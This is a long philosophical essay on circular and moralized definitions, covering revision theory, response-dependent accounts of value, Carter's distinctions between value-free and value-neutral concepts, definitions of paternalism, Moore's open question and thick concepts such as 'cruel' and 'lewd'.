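Mathematicians often use definitions that look circular. For example, they define the powers of a number m by two rules, m⁰ = 1 and mⁿ⁺¹ = mⁿ × m. The second rule defines each power by the one before it, so a person calculating 2³ reaches 2⁰ after three steps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this circularity is only on the surface, because mathematicians can prove that an equivalent, non-circular definition exists.

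Other circular definitions never unwind like this. The traditional theory of definition excludes them because it requires that people be able to replace any sentence containing a defined term with an equivalent one that doesn't. Anil Gupta and Nuel Belnap dropped this requirement in *The Revision Theory of Truth* (1993). They treat a circular definition as a rule for revising a guess about what the term applies to. One starts with any guess and uses it to interpret the term wherever it appears in the definition. This produces a new list of things the term applies to, which serves as the next guess. If something eventually stays on the list whatever the first guess was, the term definitely applies to it, and if it eventually stays off whatever the first guess was, the term definitely doesn't.

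Self-defence provides a moral example. Suppose that an aggressor is someone who attacks a person who is not an aggressor. This definition ignores excessive force and much else, but it is circular because attacking an aggressor might be self-defence or the defence of someone else. Now suppose that Ann attacks nobody, Bill attacks Ann, Carl attacks Bill to stop him, and Dora and Ed attack each other. The table begins with the guess that nobody is an aggressor.

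| | Ann | Bill | Carl | Dora | Ed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First guess | no | no | no | no | no |
| Round 1 | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Round 2 | no | yes | no | no | no |
| Round 3 | no | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Round 4 | no | yes | no | no | no |

In round 1, everyone who attacked anybody counts as an aggressor, because the first guess was that all the targets were innocent. Round 2 uses those results. Carl attacked only Bill, who now counts as an aggressor, so Carl no longer counts as one.

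Ann, Bill and Carl would end up with the same verdicts from any first guess. Ann attacked nobody, so she is cleared from round 1 onwards. That makes Bill an aggressor from round 2 at the latest, which clears Carl from round 3 at the latest. But the verdicts on Dora and Ed keep changing. If the first guess had been that only one of them was an aggressor, that one would have remained an aggressor and the other would have been cleared.

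Revision theorists call a case pathological if it gets no definite verdict, as with Dora and Ed. They call it paradoxical if its verdict never settles, whatever the first guess. A man who attacked only himself would be an aggressor if and only if he was not one, much as the sentence "What I am now saying is not true" seems to be true if and only if it isn't.

Some circular definitions don't settle any cases. *When Are Circular Definitions A Problem?* gives the example of defining a big dog as one that is not small and a small dog as one that is not big. Any way of sorting dogs into two groups fits both definitions. The definition of an aggressor does better because it also depends on who attacked whom.

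It also seems right that there is no verdict on Dora and Ed. Both can claim self-defence, and nothing in the story reveals who started the fight. A better definition would probably mention who attacked first.

A circularly defined concept may not sort everything into what falls under it and what does not, but a rule that excluded it for this reason would also exclude "bald", as the Stanford Encyclopedia notes. Circular definitions also don't allow people to prove things they shouldn't. In the revision theory, no circular definition, however vicious, has any new consequences that can be stated without the defined term. The definition of an aggressor therefore cannot by itself prove that Bill did anything *wrong*.

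### Values and the responses they merit

David Wiggins and John McDowell defended a circle between values and people's responses to them. In "A Sensible Subjectivism?" (1987), Wiggins proposed that something is good if and only if it makes a certain feeling of approval appropriate. "Appropriate" is an evaluative word, so the proposal looks circular. Okuda's Japanese summary of the essay, *デイヴィッド・ウィギンズ「感受的主観主義？」*, explains that Wiggins considered the circle benign because he was not trying to define value words in value-free terms. His aim was to "elucidate the concept of value by displaying its actual involvement with the sentiments" (quoted in Rossi and Tappolet, *The Evolutionary Debunker Meets Sentimental Realism*).

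*Projection and Truth in Ethics* (McDowell 1988) uses comedy as its main example. We cannot explain funny things as those that make people laugh, because people also laugh from embarrassment. The relevant response is amusement, which perhaps we can understand only as finding something comic. We can understand nausea, by contrast, without any prior idea of what is nauseating.

Blackburn offered a choice between treating the moral features of things as the parents of our sentiments or as their children. McDowell suggested that they might instead be siblings, so that neither could be explained before the other. He argued that philosophers had overlooked this possibility, though he did not insist that comedy really works this way.

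*Are Moral Qualities Response-dependent?* (Cuneo 2001) reports McDowell's proposal that moral qualities are dispositions to elicit *merited* responses in appropriate people. The word "merited" matters because crowds have often enjoyed watching cruelty. If we say that cruelty merits a kind of horror, we have to distinguish it from the horror some people feel when they watch surgery, and it is hard to do so without mentioning cruelty.

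An explanation like this can still inform us because it connects to how people correct themselves. Wiggins thought that values and responses develop in pairs, such as the funny and amusement. Once a pair exists, people can ask whether something really has what the response requires. Someone horrified by a report of an amputation may learn that it saved the patient's life and stop thinking it cruel, even if the horror remains. People can also begin with the response and work out more exactly what merits it.

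Rossi and Tappolet face the charge that such a circle is too small to be interesting. On their version, a person is admirable if and only if admiration for that person is appropriate, and admiration is appropriate when it is accurate, that is, when the person is admirable. They admit the circle, but reply that we have nothing more fundamental than admiration to rely on when we try to find out who is admirable. This is a substantial claim about how we learn about values, and it could be false. But their version still fails Humberstone's test, because we can't establish that admiration is accurate without establishing that the person is admirable.

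In *Buck-passing and the right kind of reasons*, Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (2006) think that Wiggins's circle is acceptable. They think the circle arises because sentiments themselves involve evaluations, but we can know that someone values a thing without knowing whether it is valuable. This seems right about the sentiments, but it leaves open how we can tell which of them are appropriate.

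A philosopher might prefer a circular account to a non-circular one if the non-circular one has counterexamples. On a popular view, something is valuable if there are reasons to favour it. Roger Crisp imagined a demon who will punish us severely unless we desire a saucer of mud. We then have an excellent reason to desire the mud, but it is still worthless. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen found exceptions to several proposals for excluding reasons like this one. A simple remedy is to count only reasons that come from whatever makes the thing valuable. That deals with the demon, but the account now uses the concept of value to explain value. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen thought that such an account could still inform people who have the concepts of value and of a reason but are unclear about how the two are related.

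A circular definition does not help people who have neither concept. Someone who has never been amused will learn nothing from being told that funny things merit amusement and that to be amused is to find something funny. This objection is correct but limited, because hardly anyone learns these concepts from definitions. McDowell suggested that learning to tell amusement from other kinds of laughter may be the same as coming to find some things comic, and children presumably do this through examples.

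A more worrying problem is that the account gives so little help to people who have both concepts but apply them differently. Two teachers in the 1950s might disagree about whether caning a boy is cruel. One is horrified and thinks her horror is merited, while the other feels none and thinks the horror is sentimental. Both could accept everything that Wiggins and McDowell wrote about values and responses. McDowell believed that people could use their other ethical concepts, each also open to criticism, to look for reasons to prefer one response to another, but he did not promise that they would find any. The teachers would have to argue about pain, humiliation and whether caning does any good.

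### Definitions and reasons

Moral disputes about loaded words mostly concern the third fault, circular justification. Suppose we define coercing people as making them do something by a wrongful threat. This definition doesn't use the word "coerce", so it isn't analytically circular. It needn't be inferentially circular either. To know whether a threat was coercive, we have to know whether it was wrongful, but we might learn that by discovering that it broke a promise, without any opinion about coercion.

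Because this definition is not circular, we can replace "coercive" with the defining words wherever it occurs. "The boycott was wrong because it was coercive" then becomes "The boycott was wrong because it forced the company to act by a wrongful threat". Traditionally, a defined term must be eliminable in this way, and eliminating "coercive" here lets us see that the argument is circular.

As critics object, people can't apply such a definition without already knowing whether the boycott was wrong, but they don't need to know beforehand whether it was coercive.

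An independent argument would get rid of the circle. If the union had signed an agreement not to organize boycotts, that would be a reason to think this one was wrong. But the broken agreement would then be doing all the work. Calling the boycott coercive would tell people what kind of wrong it was, which may be worth knowing, but it would not be a further reason to think it wrong. (It could be a reason if "wrongful" meant only pro tanto wrong and the question was whether the boycott was wrong all things considered.)

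The definition of an aggressor has the opposite combination. It openly uses its own term, but someone who says that Bill did wrong because he was an aggressor has given a real reason. We worked out that Bill was an aggressor from who attacked whom, without judging whether anybody had acted wrongly. The speaker still needs the premise that aggression is wrong, which a pacifist would accept and a duellist might not. The pacifist would also condemn Carl, and might complain that the definition excuses him. Whoever wrote it probably thought that defending people is permissible, but the pacifist can apply the definition without agreeing.

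## What it means for a definition to be neutral

The pacifist can apply the definition of an aggressor without sharing the views of whoever wrote it, so many people would call the definition neutral. "Neutral" also has several other meanings, and philosophers arguing over whether moral and political concepts can be neutral have often meant different things by it. The political philosopher Ian Carter tried to separate these meanings in a 2015 essay, mostly using examples about freedom.

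### Value-free, value-neutral and value-independent

Carter calls a concept *value-free* if its definition contains no evaluative terms. *Ethical detachment in defining freedom* (van der Bijl 2019) reports Carter's example, Hillel Steiner's definition of unfreedom, which holds that a person is unfree to do something if and only if another person's action would make it impossible. To find out whether a woman in a locked basement is unfree to leave, we only need to know whether somebody locked her in. It doesn't matter whether he was a kidnapper, a prison guard or a friend who thought the basement was empty.

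A concept is *value-neutral*, in Carter's sense, if people can use it without implying that one of a set of rival moral views is better than the others. Carter thinks no concept is neutral between all conceivable views, so we have to say which ones are in the set. For example, some philosophers think that only pleasure is good for people, and others think that it is good for people to get what they want. Both groups can agree that harming people means making them worse off. Ben Bradley has argued that a definition of harm should be neutral in this way. But this definition is not value-free, because "worse off" is an evaluative term.

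A concept is *value-independent* if theoretical considerations alone justify its definition, without any appeal to ethics. A zoologist might define lions by their DNA because that definition explains more about the animals than one based on manes and teeth. Carter thinks political concepts such as freedom are never completely value-independent, because they are part of the moral outlooks of the people who use them.

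People can have moral reasons for wanting a value-free definition. Suppose a government thinks poverty is unjust and wants to end it. It might define poor households as those with less than 60% of the median income because applying that definition takes no moral judgement. Officials who had to decide which households were poor through no fault of their own might leave out people they disapproved of.

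Carter gives a similar reason in an interview, *Grounding Equal Freedom* (Carter and Costella 2021). Liberals generally treat freedom as an independent standard for judging societies, so they can't define it as the absence of violations of property rights. If they did, they could not ask whether a system of property rights left people free enough. (Carter's attempt to measure freedom starts from the same thought.)

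A definition can be value-free without being value-neutral, and the other way round. The table sorts four definitions that Carter discusses.

| Definition | Value-free? | Value-neutral? |
|---|---|---|
| Steiner: people are unfree to do what another person's action would make impossible | yes | no |
| Felix Oppenheim: people are unfree, with respect to someone, to do what that person would prevent or punish | yes | yes, between some liberals and socialists |
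| John Rawls: justice is equal liberty | no | yes, between the theories that accept it |
| Ronald Dworkin: liberty is being able to do what one could do in an ideally egalitarian society | no | no |

The difference between Steiner and Oppenheim is smaller than it appears in the table. Steiner's definition does not count threats as restrictions on freedom, since a thief who risks prison can still steal. Anyone who thinks laws restrict freedom by threatening punishment will find this one-sided. But neither definition counts illness as a source of unfreedom, and van der Bijl thinks Oppenheim's is value-neutral only to a small extent.

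Oppenheim's and Rawls's definitions are examples of what Carter calls *normative* value-neutrality, which lets people with different moral theories use the same concept when they argue about what to do. *Metatheoretical* value-neutrality is meant to describe what rival theories have in common. Gerald MacCallum proposed in 1967 that every claim about freedom refers to an agent, something that might constrain the agent, and something the agent might do or become. Someone who says that bars make a prisoner unfree and someone who says that cravings make an alcoholic unfree both make claims of this form. MacCallum's formula is neutral between them because it leaves open whether cravings count as constraints, so it can't settle whether the alcoholic is free.

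Carter and the legal philosopher Matthew Kramer use "value-neutral" differently. As Radoilska explains in *Distinguishing Value-Neutrality from Value-Independence*, Kramer calls a claim "value-neutral" if we can find out whether it holds without making any ethical judgements, which is roughly what Carter means by "value-free". Kramer could therefore call Steiner's definition of unfreedom value-neutral and Carter could deny it without the two actually disagreeing. Below, "value-neutral" is used in Carter's sense.

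### How many values to avoid

Radoilska also distinguishes narrow from wide neutrality. A description is narrowly neutral if it takes no stance on the value in question, and widely neutral if it relies on no moral values at all. Some economists of the Austrian School ask only for narrow neutrality. They want to explain a policy's effects without evaluating the policy or its effects, but they allow the explanation to rely on other evaluations.

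Is narrow neutrality enough to avoid begging the question? Suppose a father reads his sixteen-year-old daughter's diary because he fears she is taking drugs, and her mother says he has invaded the girl's privacy. They agree to define invading people's privacy as looking at what they keep to themselves without permission from someone entitled to give it. This definition is narrowly neutral, since it takes no stance on whether privacy is valuable or invading it is wrong. It is not widely neutral, because to apply it the parents have to decide who is entitled to give permission.

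If both parents think that only the daughter is entitled to give permission, the definition is neutral between them. They agree that the father invaded her privacy and can argue about whether his fears justified it. But if the father thinks that parents are entitled to read whatever their children write while they live at home, the mother can call what he did an invasion of privacy only by assuming that he is wrong about parental authority, which is what they disagree about.

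So narrow neutrality is enough if nobody in the argument disputes the other values that the definition relies on. That depends on who is arguing, so we can't tell by reading the definition. The parents would be safer with a widely neutral definition that they could both apply, such as "reading what people have written and tried to keep from you". Under that definition, wartime codebreaking would also be an invasion of the enemy's privacy, but that is tolerable if an invasion of privacy can sometimes be easy to justify.

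Radoilska accepts that narrow neutrality can prevent question-begging, but warns that people who mistake it for wide neutrality may stop examining their assumptions too soon. Even wide neutrality doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. The members of Congress who proposed the Fourteenth Amendment, which promises Americans the equal protection of the laws, did not think it outlawed racially segregated schools, which stayed segregated for some 90 more years. An inspector could have compared black and white schools by counting their teachers, books and desks, without making any moral judgements. But choosing to count only these things, and to ignore the humiliation of being kept apart, would have favoured the segregationists. Radoilska thinks the lawmakers' mistake came partly from unexamined assumptions about what was relevant and comparable.

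### The case against neutral political concepts

Some philosophers think that the search for neutral definitions in politics is misguided. In 1956, W. B. Gallie argued that certain concepts, including art, democracy and social justice, are *essentially contested*. When people call a country a democracy, for example, they credit it with a complex achievement, and they disagree, often reasonably, about which parts of that achievement matter most. Gallie compared such concepts to a championship whose title belongs to the team that plays the game best, with no agreed method of scoring. Each team has its own style, which its supporters insist is how the game ought to be played. Anyone who defined "the champions" as the fastest team would be siding with that team's supporters.

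Gallie's argument makes it unlikely that any detailed definition of democracy will be value-neutral among everyone who uses the word. But such a definition could still be value-free. For example, people who disagree about what true democracy is can still check which countries hold multiparty elections. Disputes about "harm" and "coercion" may work differently, because these are mostly words for complaints, while Gallie was describing words for achievements.

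William Connolly developed Gallie's idea in *The Terms of Political Discourse* (1974). He argued that we group different acts under one name for a purpose, often a moral one, and that without this purpose we would not know how to apply the name to new cases. Suppose we define theft as carrying off someone else's property. An employee who copies a customer list onto a memory stick leaves the original in place. Whether we should call this theft seems to depend on why theft is wrong, which the definition leaves out.

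Oppenheim answered such arguments by saying that political scientists need concepts that people with different values can apply in the same way. On his definition of freedom, laws against theft make people unfree to steal, and someone who says so is not criticizing the laws. People may have had a moral reason for introducing a concept, but they don't have to repeat that reason every time they use it.

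Carter's distinctions help Oppenheim, though not in the way he wanted. Connolly has a good argument against value-independence, because our reasons for preferring one definition of theft to another may well be moral. But the definition we choose can still be value-free. Connolly is right, however, that someone will have to revise that definition when new technologies such as memory sticks appear, and will probably have to think about morals to do so.

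Charles Taylor made a different objection in *Neutrality in Political Science*. He argued that a theory explaining how people behave in politics usually supports some values over others, because it contains a view of what people need. He was rejecting the view that political science, like engineering, can tell us how to reach our goals but must get those goals from elsewhere. For example, if researchers find that long unemployment makes people feel worthless and then vote for would-be dictators, that is a reason to reduce unemployment, and we would need an opposing reason to justify not doing so.

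Taylor may be right about theories, but a definition can be value-free even if everyone makes the same value judgment about the facts. Ernest Nagel pointed out in *The Structure of Science* (1961) that a biologist can judge an animal to be anaemic without judging that anaemia is bad. Nearly everyone thinks it is bad, but a blood count can still show which animals have it.

The most sweeping attack came from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (not the Gerald Dworkin who wrote about paternalism). He used the name "archimedeans" for philosophers who try to analyse morality from a neutral position outside it, and argued that we can no more step outside morality to judge it than we can step outside reason. On his view, we can explain what liberty is only through our other values, which is why his definition refers to an ideally egalitarian society. Awkwardly, this means that an heiress who complains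 that a tax reduces her liberty will be told that in an ideally egalitarian society she would never have had the money. Even if she is wrong to oppose the tax, a definition of liberty ought to let her state her complaint.

According to van der Bijl, Carter agrees that freedom is part of an ethical theory, but compares such theories to a stone dome. A very general concept, such as goodness, is at the top. Each stone rests on others below it, and the lowest ones rest on the ground, which represents observable facts. A concept at the bottom can have a value-free definition even though it helps to hold up the rest. Carter thinks that if an ethical theory were instead like a flat disc, with every value depending on all the others, applying it would take "monumental powers of reflection". This reply isn't decisive, since morality might be that difficult. But a prisoner's wife hardly seems to need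 a theory of equality to know that he isn't free.

Carter separates essentially evaluative terms, such as "cruel", from terms like "slobber", which describes a way of eating. People who care about table manners use "slobber" with disgust, but others can use it without any. Olsthoorn, in *Analysing Essentially Evaluative Concepts*, applies this distinction to politics. It is unusual but intelligible to reject freedom altogether, so "freedom" belongs with "slobber". By contrast, Olsthoorn thinks that anyone who sincerely calls an arrangement just but wrong has failed to grasp what "just" means. Settling what counts as just requires moral argument, although conceptual analysis can still show how justice is related to rights and blame.

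Olsthoorn's test may be too strict. Flew allowed that an injustice might be justified. Similarly, a judge could say that a long prison sentence would be just but wrong to impose on a dying man. "Just" would still be essentially evaluative if being just always counted in a sentence's favour.

### Paternalism as a test case

Paternalism is a useful test case because many people who dislike the word support heroin bans and seat belt laws. Grill's *Normative and non-normative concepts* compares three ways of defining paternalism.

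A non-normative definition describes paternalism without moral judgment. Donald VanDeVeer's definition, for example, is roughly that people behave paternalistically if they aim to benefit someone contrary to that person's current preference, intention or disposition. VanDeVeer thought that a definition had to be morally neutral, because otherwise calling an act paternalistic would beg the question. Gerald Dworkin, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, more cautiously recommends trying non-normative terms first and accepting normative ones only if the non-normative ones fail to capture the relevant phenomena.

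Grill thinks VanDeVeer exaggerated the danger. Betrayal may be bad by definition, but people can still argue rationally about whether someone has betrayed a friend. VanDeVeer's definition also covers a doctor who tells a smoker about the risks when the smoker would rather not hear them. If this is paternalism, it is unclear why anyone should worry about paternalism.

If a definition of paternalism is normatively charged, then the fact that an act is paternalistic always counts against it. Seana Shiffrin's definition seems to be one. It requires, among other things, that one person substitute their judgement or agency for another's, over interests or matters that legitimately lie within the other's control. We can't apply this definition without deciding what people are entitled to control, so it is moralized. Grill objects that people who see nothing wrong with what Shiffrin calls paternalism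 would have to say that no paternalism exists, though they thought they were defending it.

Emma Bullock rejects both approaches in *A Normatively Neutral Definition of Paternalism* (2015). She wants a definition that is neutral between supporters and opponents of paternalism but also explains why paternalism matters morally. VanDeVeer's definition doesn't explain this well, and Shiffrin's isn't neutral enough.

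Bullock's thesis, *Informed consent and justified hard paternalism* (2012), argues that doctors may interfere paternalistically when a patient's choice conflicts with the patient's best interests. Bullock could still say this if paternalism were pro tanto wrong by definition. But under that definition, someone who thought that overruling certain patients needed no justification could not call it paternalism, even if they agreed with Bullock about what doctors should do.

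Bullock's starting point was a definition that David Archard published in 1990. In outline, one person behaves paternalistically towards another if and only if:

1. the first person aims to deny or reduce the second's choice about something that concerns the second's own good;
2. the first person's main reason is a belief that this will promote the second's good;
3. the first person discounts the second's belief that it will not.

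Archard did not think that paternalism is always wrong, even pro tanto. As Grill explains, Archard thought it involves two duties: to promote people's well-being and, at least according to anti-paternalists, to respect their choices. This explains why paternalism is worth arguing about but leaves open which duty should take priority.

Bullock kept this conflict between benevolence and interference, but found that Archard's definition misses some clear instances of paternalism, and revised all three conditions. A doctor who secretly withholds a diagnosis to spare a patient distress seems paternalistic, but the patient doesn't know and so has no belief for the doctor to discount, as the third condition requires. A smoker may agree that she would benefit if her husband threw away her cigarettes, and still object when he does. The second condition is hard to apply to mixed motives. Scoccia (2018),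 in *The Routledge Handbook of the Philosophy of Paternalism*, suggests that concern for drinkers may have been necessary but not sufficient for Prohibition to pass in the United States. It may not have been the main reason either. On the first condition, Grill objects to definitions that count people as paternalistic when they only believe they are interfering.

Dropping the third condition and requiring actual interference without consent would deal with most of these cases. The resulting definition would resemble Gerald Dworkin's analysis, or the definition that Scoccia calls standard, which requires interference against people's will and for their own good. Scoccia notices that "for their own good" can describe either a motive or a justification. We can apply the definition without evaluating anything if the phrase describes a motive, because we only need to know what the interfering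 person believed. If it describes a justification, we have to judge whether the interference really benefits anyone.

A definition can require still more judgement to apply. Some philosophers who dislike paternalism but support a policy that looks paternalistic search for another justification and conclude that the policy is not really paternalistic. Peter de Marneffe suggested that they must be using a definition on which an act is paternalistic only if no good non-paternalistic reason is sufficient to justify it. Scoccia gives an example that makes this definition attractive. A religious cult bans murder purely to save would-be murderers from damnation, believing that the victims go straight to heaven. It sounds odd to call a ban on murder paternalistic. But on this definition, we must know whether a policy has another adequate justification before we can say that it isn't paternalistic,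 so nobody can use the claim that it isn't paternalistic to defend it.

Grill prefers a *value-focused* definition, on which paternalism promotes someone's good at the expense of that person's liberty. This definition is not value-free, because a health campaign that does no good cannot be paternalistic, however intrusive it is. Nor is it neutral between all moral views, since anyone who denied that liberty had any value would have to deny that paternalism exists. But hardly anyone denies that liberty has value. In Carter's terms, the definition is value-neutral between people who value both liberty and a person's good, because they can all use it while disagreeing about which matters more.

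A definition without moral terms doesn't guarantee agreement about cases. John Stuart Mill described a man about to cross a bridge that he doesn't know is unsafe. Begon, in *Recent Work on Paternalism*, thinks stopping him to make sure he knows would surely not be paternalist. Scoccia disagrees, because the man intends to cross this bridge now, and whoever stops him overrides that intention. Their definitions are very similar, but it is unclear what counts as acting against the man's will, because he wants to cross the bridge and does not want to fall in the river.

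Two cases in *Paternalism and Rights* (Groll 2018) separate the definitions more sharply. Fatima loves loud concerts, and her doctors have warned that she may lose her hearing within a year unless she wears earplugs. Her friend Rob hides her car keys to stop her going to a concert. This is paternalistic on almost any definition, including one that says paternalism violates people's rights for their own good. In the second case, Fatima can get to the concert only in Rob's car, which he knows she will take with or without permission, so he hides his own keys. Many people would still call Rob paternalistic, and he counts as paternalistic under VanDeVeer's and Archard's definitions. But he seems to have violated none of Fatima's rights, because the keys are his.

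In a third version, Fatima is ten years old and Rob is her father, who refuses to let her go. Someone who defines paternalism as a violation of rights can say, as Shiffrin does, that treating children like children is not paternalism. Scoccia thinks this gets the concept wrong, since a mother who forbids her small children to play with matches is a clear example of paternalism. In any case, this reply doesn't help with the second version, where Fatima is an adult.

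Groll thinks that denying that Rob is paternalistic in the second version would beg the question, and argues instead that Rob does violate a right. On this view, each competent adult has a right to be the only person who acts solely or overridingly for the sake of their own good. Others may help, but only with some kind of authorization. Groll answers the objection about presents and surprise parties by saying that people normally authorize these implicitly.

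Many people will doubt that this right exists, since it implies that Rob can wrong Fatima by hiding his own keys. But Groll offers the right as a moral claim about paternalism towards competent adults, not as part of the definition, so people who doubt it can accept that Rob was paternalistic and still argue about whether he wronged her.

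## Thick concepts: whether description can be separated from evaluation

To argue about whether Rob wronged Fatima, people need a description of what he did that doesn't already answer the question. Here they can easily give one by saying that he hid his own car keys, for her sake and against her will. Some philosophers doubt that we can always find such a description. They think if we take the evaluation out of "cruel" or "courageous", we can't use what remains to tell which acts are cruel or courageous. If they are right, non-moralized definitions of such words will fail however carefully people write them.

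The best-known argument against defining moral words in descriptive terms is about a thin one, "good".

### Moore's open question

In *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore argued that nobody can define "good" by naming a natural property, the kind that scientists study. If "good" meant "pleasant", then "pleasure is good" would tell us only that pleasure is pleasant, but people who say it think they are making a claim that others might dispute. It would also be silly to ask whether some pleasant thing was good, like asking whether a bachelor is unmarried, yet the question seems open. Moore expected the same result for every other natural property, and for the subtler proposal that good things are those we desire to desire. A clerk who wishes he cared more about promotion can still wonder whether promotion is good.

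The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005) recounts how Bertrand Russell soon turned Moore's argument against him. Moore had defined "one ought to do this" as meaning that doing it will produce the most good possible. Russell replied that "one ought to do what will produce the most good" would then mean only that what will produce the most good will produce the most good. Moore gave up the definition. Because that definition used the word "good", Moore's argument seems to threaten definitions in evaluative terms as well as purely descriptive ones.

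The paradox of analysis, which C. H. Langford raised against Moore in 1942, may threaten all definitions. If a definition has exactly the same content as the word it defines, it should be as uninformative as "good is good". If it is informative, its content must be different, so the definition is false. Something must be wrong with this argument, because some definitions are both true and informative. A child who has recognized circles for years learns something when she hears that a circle consists of all the points on a flat surface at a fixed distance from a centre.

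The usual response is to accept that people can use a concept well without being fully aware of what it contains. A true definition may then surprise them, and they may even reject it at first. This is a problem for Moore's argument if it assumes, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Russell's Moral Philosophy* reconstructs it, that any natural synonym for "good" would be obvious on reflection to every competent speaker.

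Moore's defenders can reply that the surprise normally wears off. The child soon sees that the definition only spells out what she meant by "circle". W. D. Ross argued that this never happens with "good". Even people who become convinced that only pleasure is good do not come to think that "pleasure is good" merely explains a word. That seems true of most people, although a determined hedonist could say that it isn't true of her.

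Since the 1970s, many philosophers have instead answered Moore by suggesting that "good" and "pleasant" might express distinct concepts but pick out the same property, as "water" and "H2O" do. Derek Parfit objected that the concept of water has a gap for chemists to fill, because water is whatever stuff explains how the liquid in lakes and rivers behaves. He argued that the concept of good has no such gap, because being good is not a matter of being whatever does some particular job. Philosophers have reached no consensus about this. But even if the comparison with water works, it supports only a definition that gets the extension right without giving the sense. We could use such a definition to identify which acts are cruel, but not to explain what people are saying when they call an act cruel.

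Suppose a critic objects to a definition of "coercion" by saying that we can still ask whether a threat that fits it is really coercive. This is weak evidence against the definition, since even a true definition can leave that question seeming open. A threat that fits the definition but clearly isn't coercive would be much stronger evidence.

### Rude and lewd

Moore's argument encouraged the idea that no description can commit anyone to an evaluation. In 1958, Philippa Foot tried to refute this idea with the word "rude". She claimed that anyone who accepts that an act causes offence by indicating lack of respect cannot consistently deny that it is rude. But calling an act rude condemns it, just as calling it bad does, so a plain description would entail a condemnation.

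If Foot was right, defining loaded words would be much easier than it looks. We could tell whether an act was rude by observing who was offended and why, and the evaluation would follow from the meaning of the word.

Foot was arguing against R. M. Hare, who answered by constructing similar inferences with ethnic slurs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on thick concepts, critics now commonly make the same reply with terms that many people find objectionable, such as "lewd":

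1. The dance was an overt sexual display.
2. So the dance was lewd.
3. So the dance was bad in a certain way.

People who see nothing wrong with sexual displays can consistently accept the first statement and reject the third. At most, they have to accept that the dance was lewd in a neutral sense, which they might signal with scare quotes or tone of voice. The same should then apply to "rude". A cartoonist who draws a dictator as a pig intends to cause offence by showing a lack of respect, and may deny that this is in any way bad.

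Foot anticipated part of this reply. Someone who admits that a thing is a dried plum may refuse to call it a prune, but it is still a prune. In the same way, the dance might be lewd even if some people won't use the word. This is a fair point about the step from "overt sexual display" to "lewd", but it makes the next step harder to defend. If every overt sexual display is lewd, and everything lewd is bad, then people who see nothing wrong with such displays have misunderstood the word "lewd", whereas it is more natural to say that they disagree with others about sexual morality.

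### McDowell's outsider

Foot and her critics took it for granted that some plain description fits all rude acts, and argued about what follows from it. In 1981, John McDowell questioned whether words like this have matching descriptions at all. He was arguing against non-cognitivists, who think that moral judgements mainly express attitudes. On the version he had in mind, someone who calls an act lewd has noticed a feature that is there whatever anyone feels about it, and has reacted to that feature with disapproval. McDowell doubted that we can always disentangle the feature from the reaction. Applied to "lewd", the argument runs as follows:

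1. If we can divide "lewd" into an evaluation and a non-evaluative description that fits exactly the same acts, then someone could learn to apply the word correctly without understanding the evaluation.
2. Nobody could learn to apply the word correctly, in new cases as well as old ones, without understanding the evaluation.
3. So we cannot divide "lewd" in this way.

The reasoning behind the first premise is that if the description alone determines what the concept applies to, it is all that anyone needs to learn. An imaginary anthropologist illustrates the appeal of the second. She has a list of 500 acts, with a note of which ones the people of some village call lewd, but she cannot imagine what bothers them about these acts. She now has to predict whether they will apply the word to a joke at a wedding, a nude statue in the town hall or a mother breastfeeding in church. McDowell thought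 that an outsider who never even tried to make sense of the villagers' attitude would not know how to apply the word to new cases, though he did not think she had to share the attitude.

A popular explanation of the anthropologist's difficulty is that evaluative concepts are *shapeless*, meaning that we cannot recognize what the things they cover have in common without using evaluative concepts. Margaret Little's example was cruelty. People can be cruel by kicking a dog, teasing someone sensitive or forgetting to invite a friend to a party, but a doctor who causes pain during a spinal tap is not being cruel. Little thought that we cannot say what the cruel acts share without relying on the concept of cruelty. Simon Kirchin made a similar point about kindness. It might be cruel to refuse chocolate to a child who badly wants it, but kind if we are worried about her teeth, and kinder still to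 share it if somebody has just hurt her feelings. It seems that further details could always change the verdict.

Shapelessness is the claim that a complete list of cruel acts, described without evaluative terms, might look like a list of unrelated things. Evaluations can still depend on the facts. McDowell could accept that if two acts are alike in every non-evaluative respect, either both are cruel or neither is.

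If cruelty is shapeless in this way, every value-free definition of it will get the extension wrong, however many conditions it includes. But shapelessness is hard to establish. We may have failed to find the pattern because it is complicated, or because people have to discover it, as they did the composition of water. In *Shapelessness in Context*, Väyrynen found no direct argument for shapelessness in the literature, and no one explicitly defending a stronger conclusion than Kirchin's, that evaluative concepts are shapeless for all we know.

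### Why definitions run out

Väyrynen also asked whether evaluation is what makes these words so hard to define. A stubbed toe, a migraine and what an injured octopus feels may all be painful, but it is difficult to say what they have in common without mentioning pain. Yet "painful" is plausibly a descriptive word. Biologists have a similar problem with terms for anatomical structures, because a structure can keep its role in an animal's development even when the genes behind it change. Even "horse" and "red" have proved hard to define in other terms. So if nobody can define "cruel" without using the concept of cruelty, that doesn't show that what the definitions leave out is an evaluation, because "cruel" may just be like most words in this respect.

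Many of these words also depend on context. An old redwood and an old bumblebee needn't be close in age, so a list of things that people have called old would baffle someone who didn't know the context of each use. Once we know the context, a pattern appears. Väyrynen thinks the same is true of many evaluative terms. Suppose in some context an act counts as selfish if the agent prefers an amount of happiness for herself to more than ten extra units of happiness for other people. We can then pick out the selfish acts without thinking about selfishness.

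It matters how the standard for applying a word is set. People can find out that a conversation is about redwoods, and so what counts as "tall" in it, without evaluating anything. But if they disagree about whether the threshold for selfishness should be ten units or a hundred, they are probably disagreeing about how much self-preference is objectionable. Väyrynen accepts that people can dispute the standard and that some contexts do not fix one. An outsider who knows the threshold could apply "selfish" as well as anyone, but insiders may need moral judgement to choose it.

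Väyrynen's comparison with pain weakens the argument that evaluation is part of what "cruel" means, but it does not help anyone define "cruel" in other terms. If cruelty is like pain, such a definition may still be impossible, for less interesting reasons. We might have to settle for a circular but informative account, like those Wiggins and McDowell gave of value.

Simon Blackburn argued that most supposedly thick concepts are descriptive. People use the words with an attitude, but they can drop or reverse it. "Frugal" is usually a compliment, but it is a criticism of someone whose main job is to provide hospitality. Blackburn therefore preferred to speak of loaded words. He wrote that "bad people moralize badly, but need not be confused", because he thought that deciding which moral quality an act has, given the plain facts, requires moral standards as well as a grasp of meanings.

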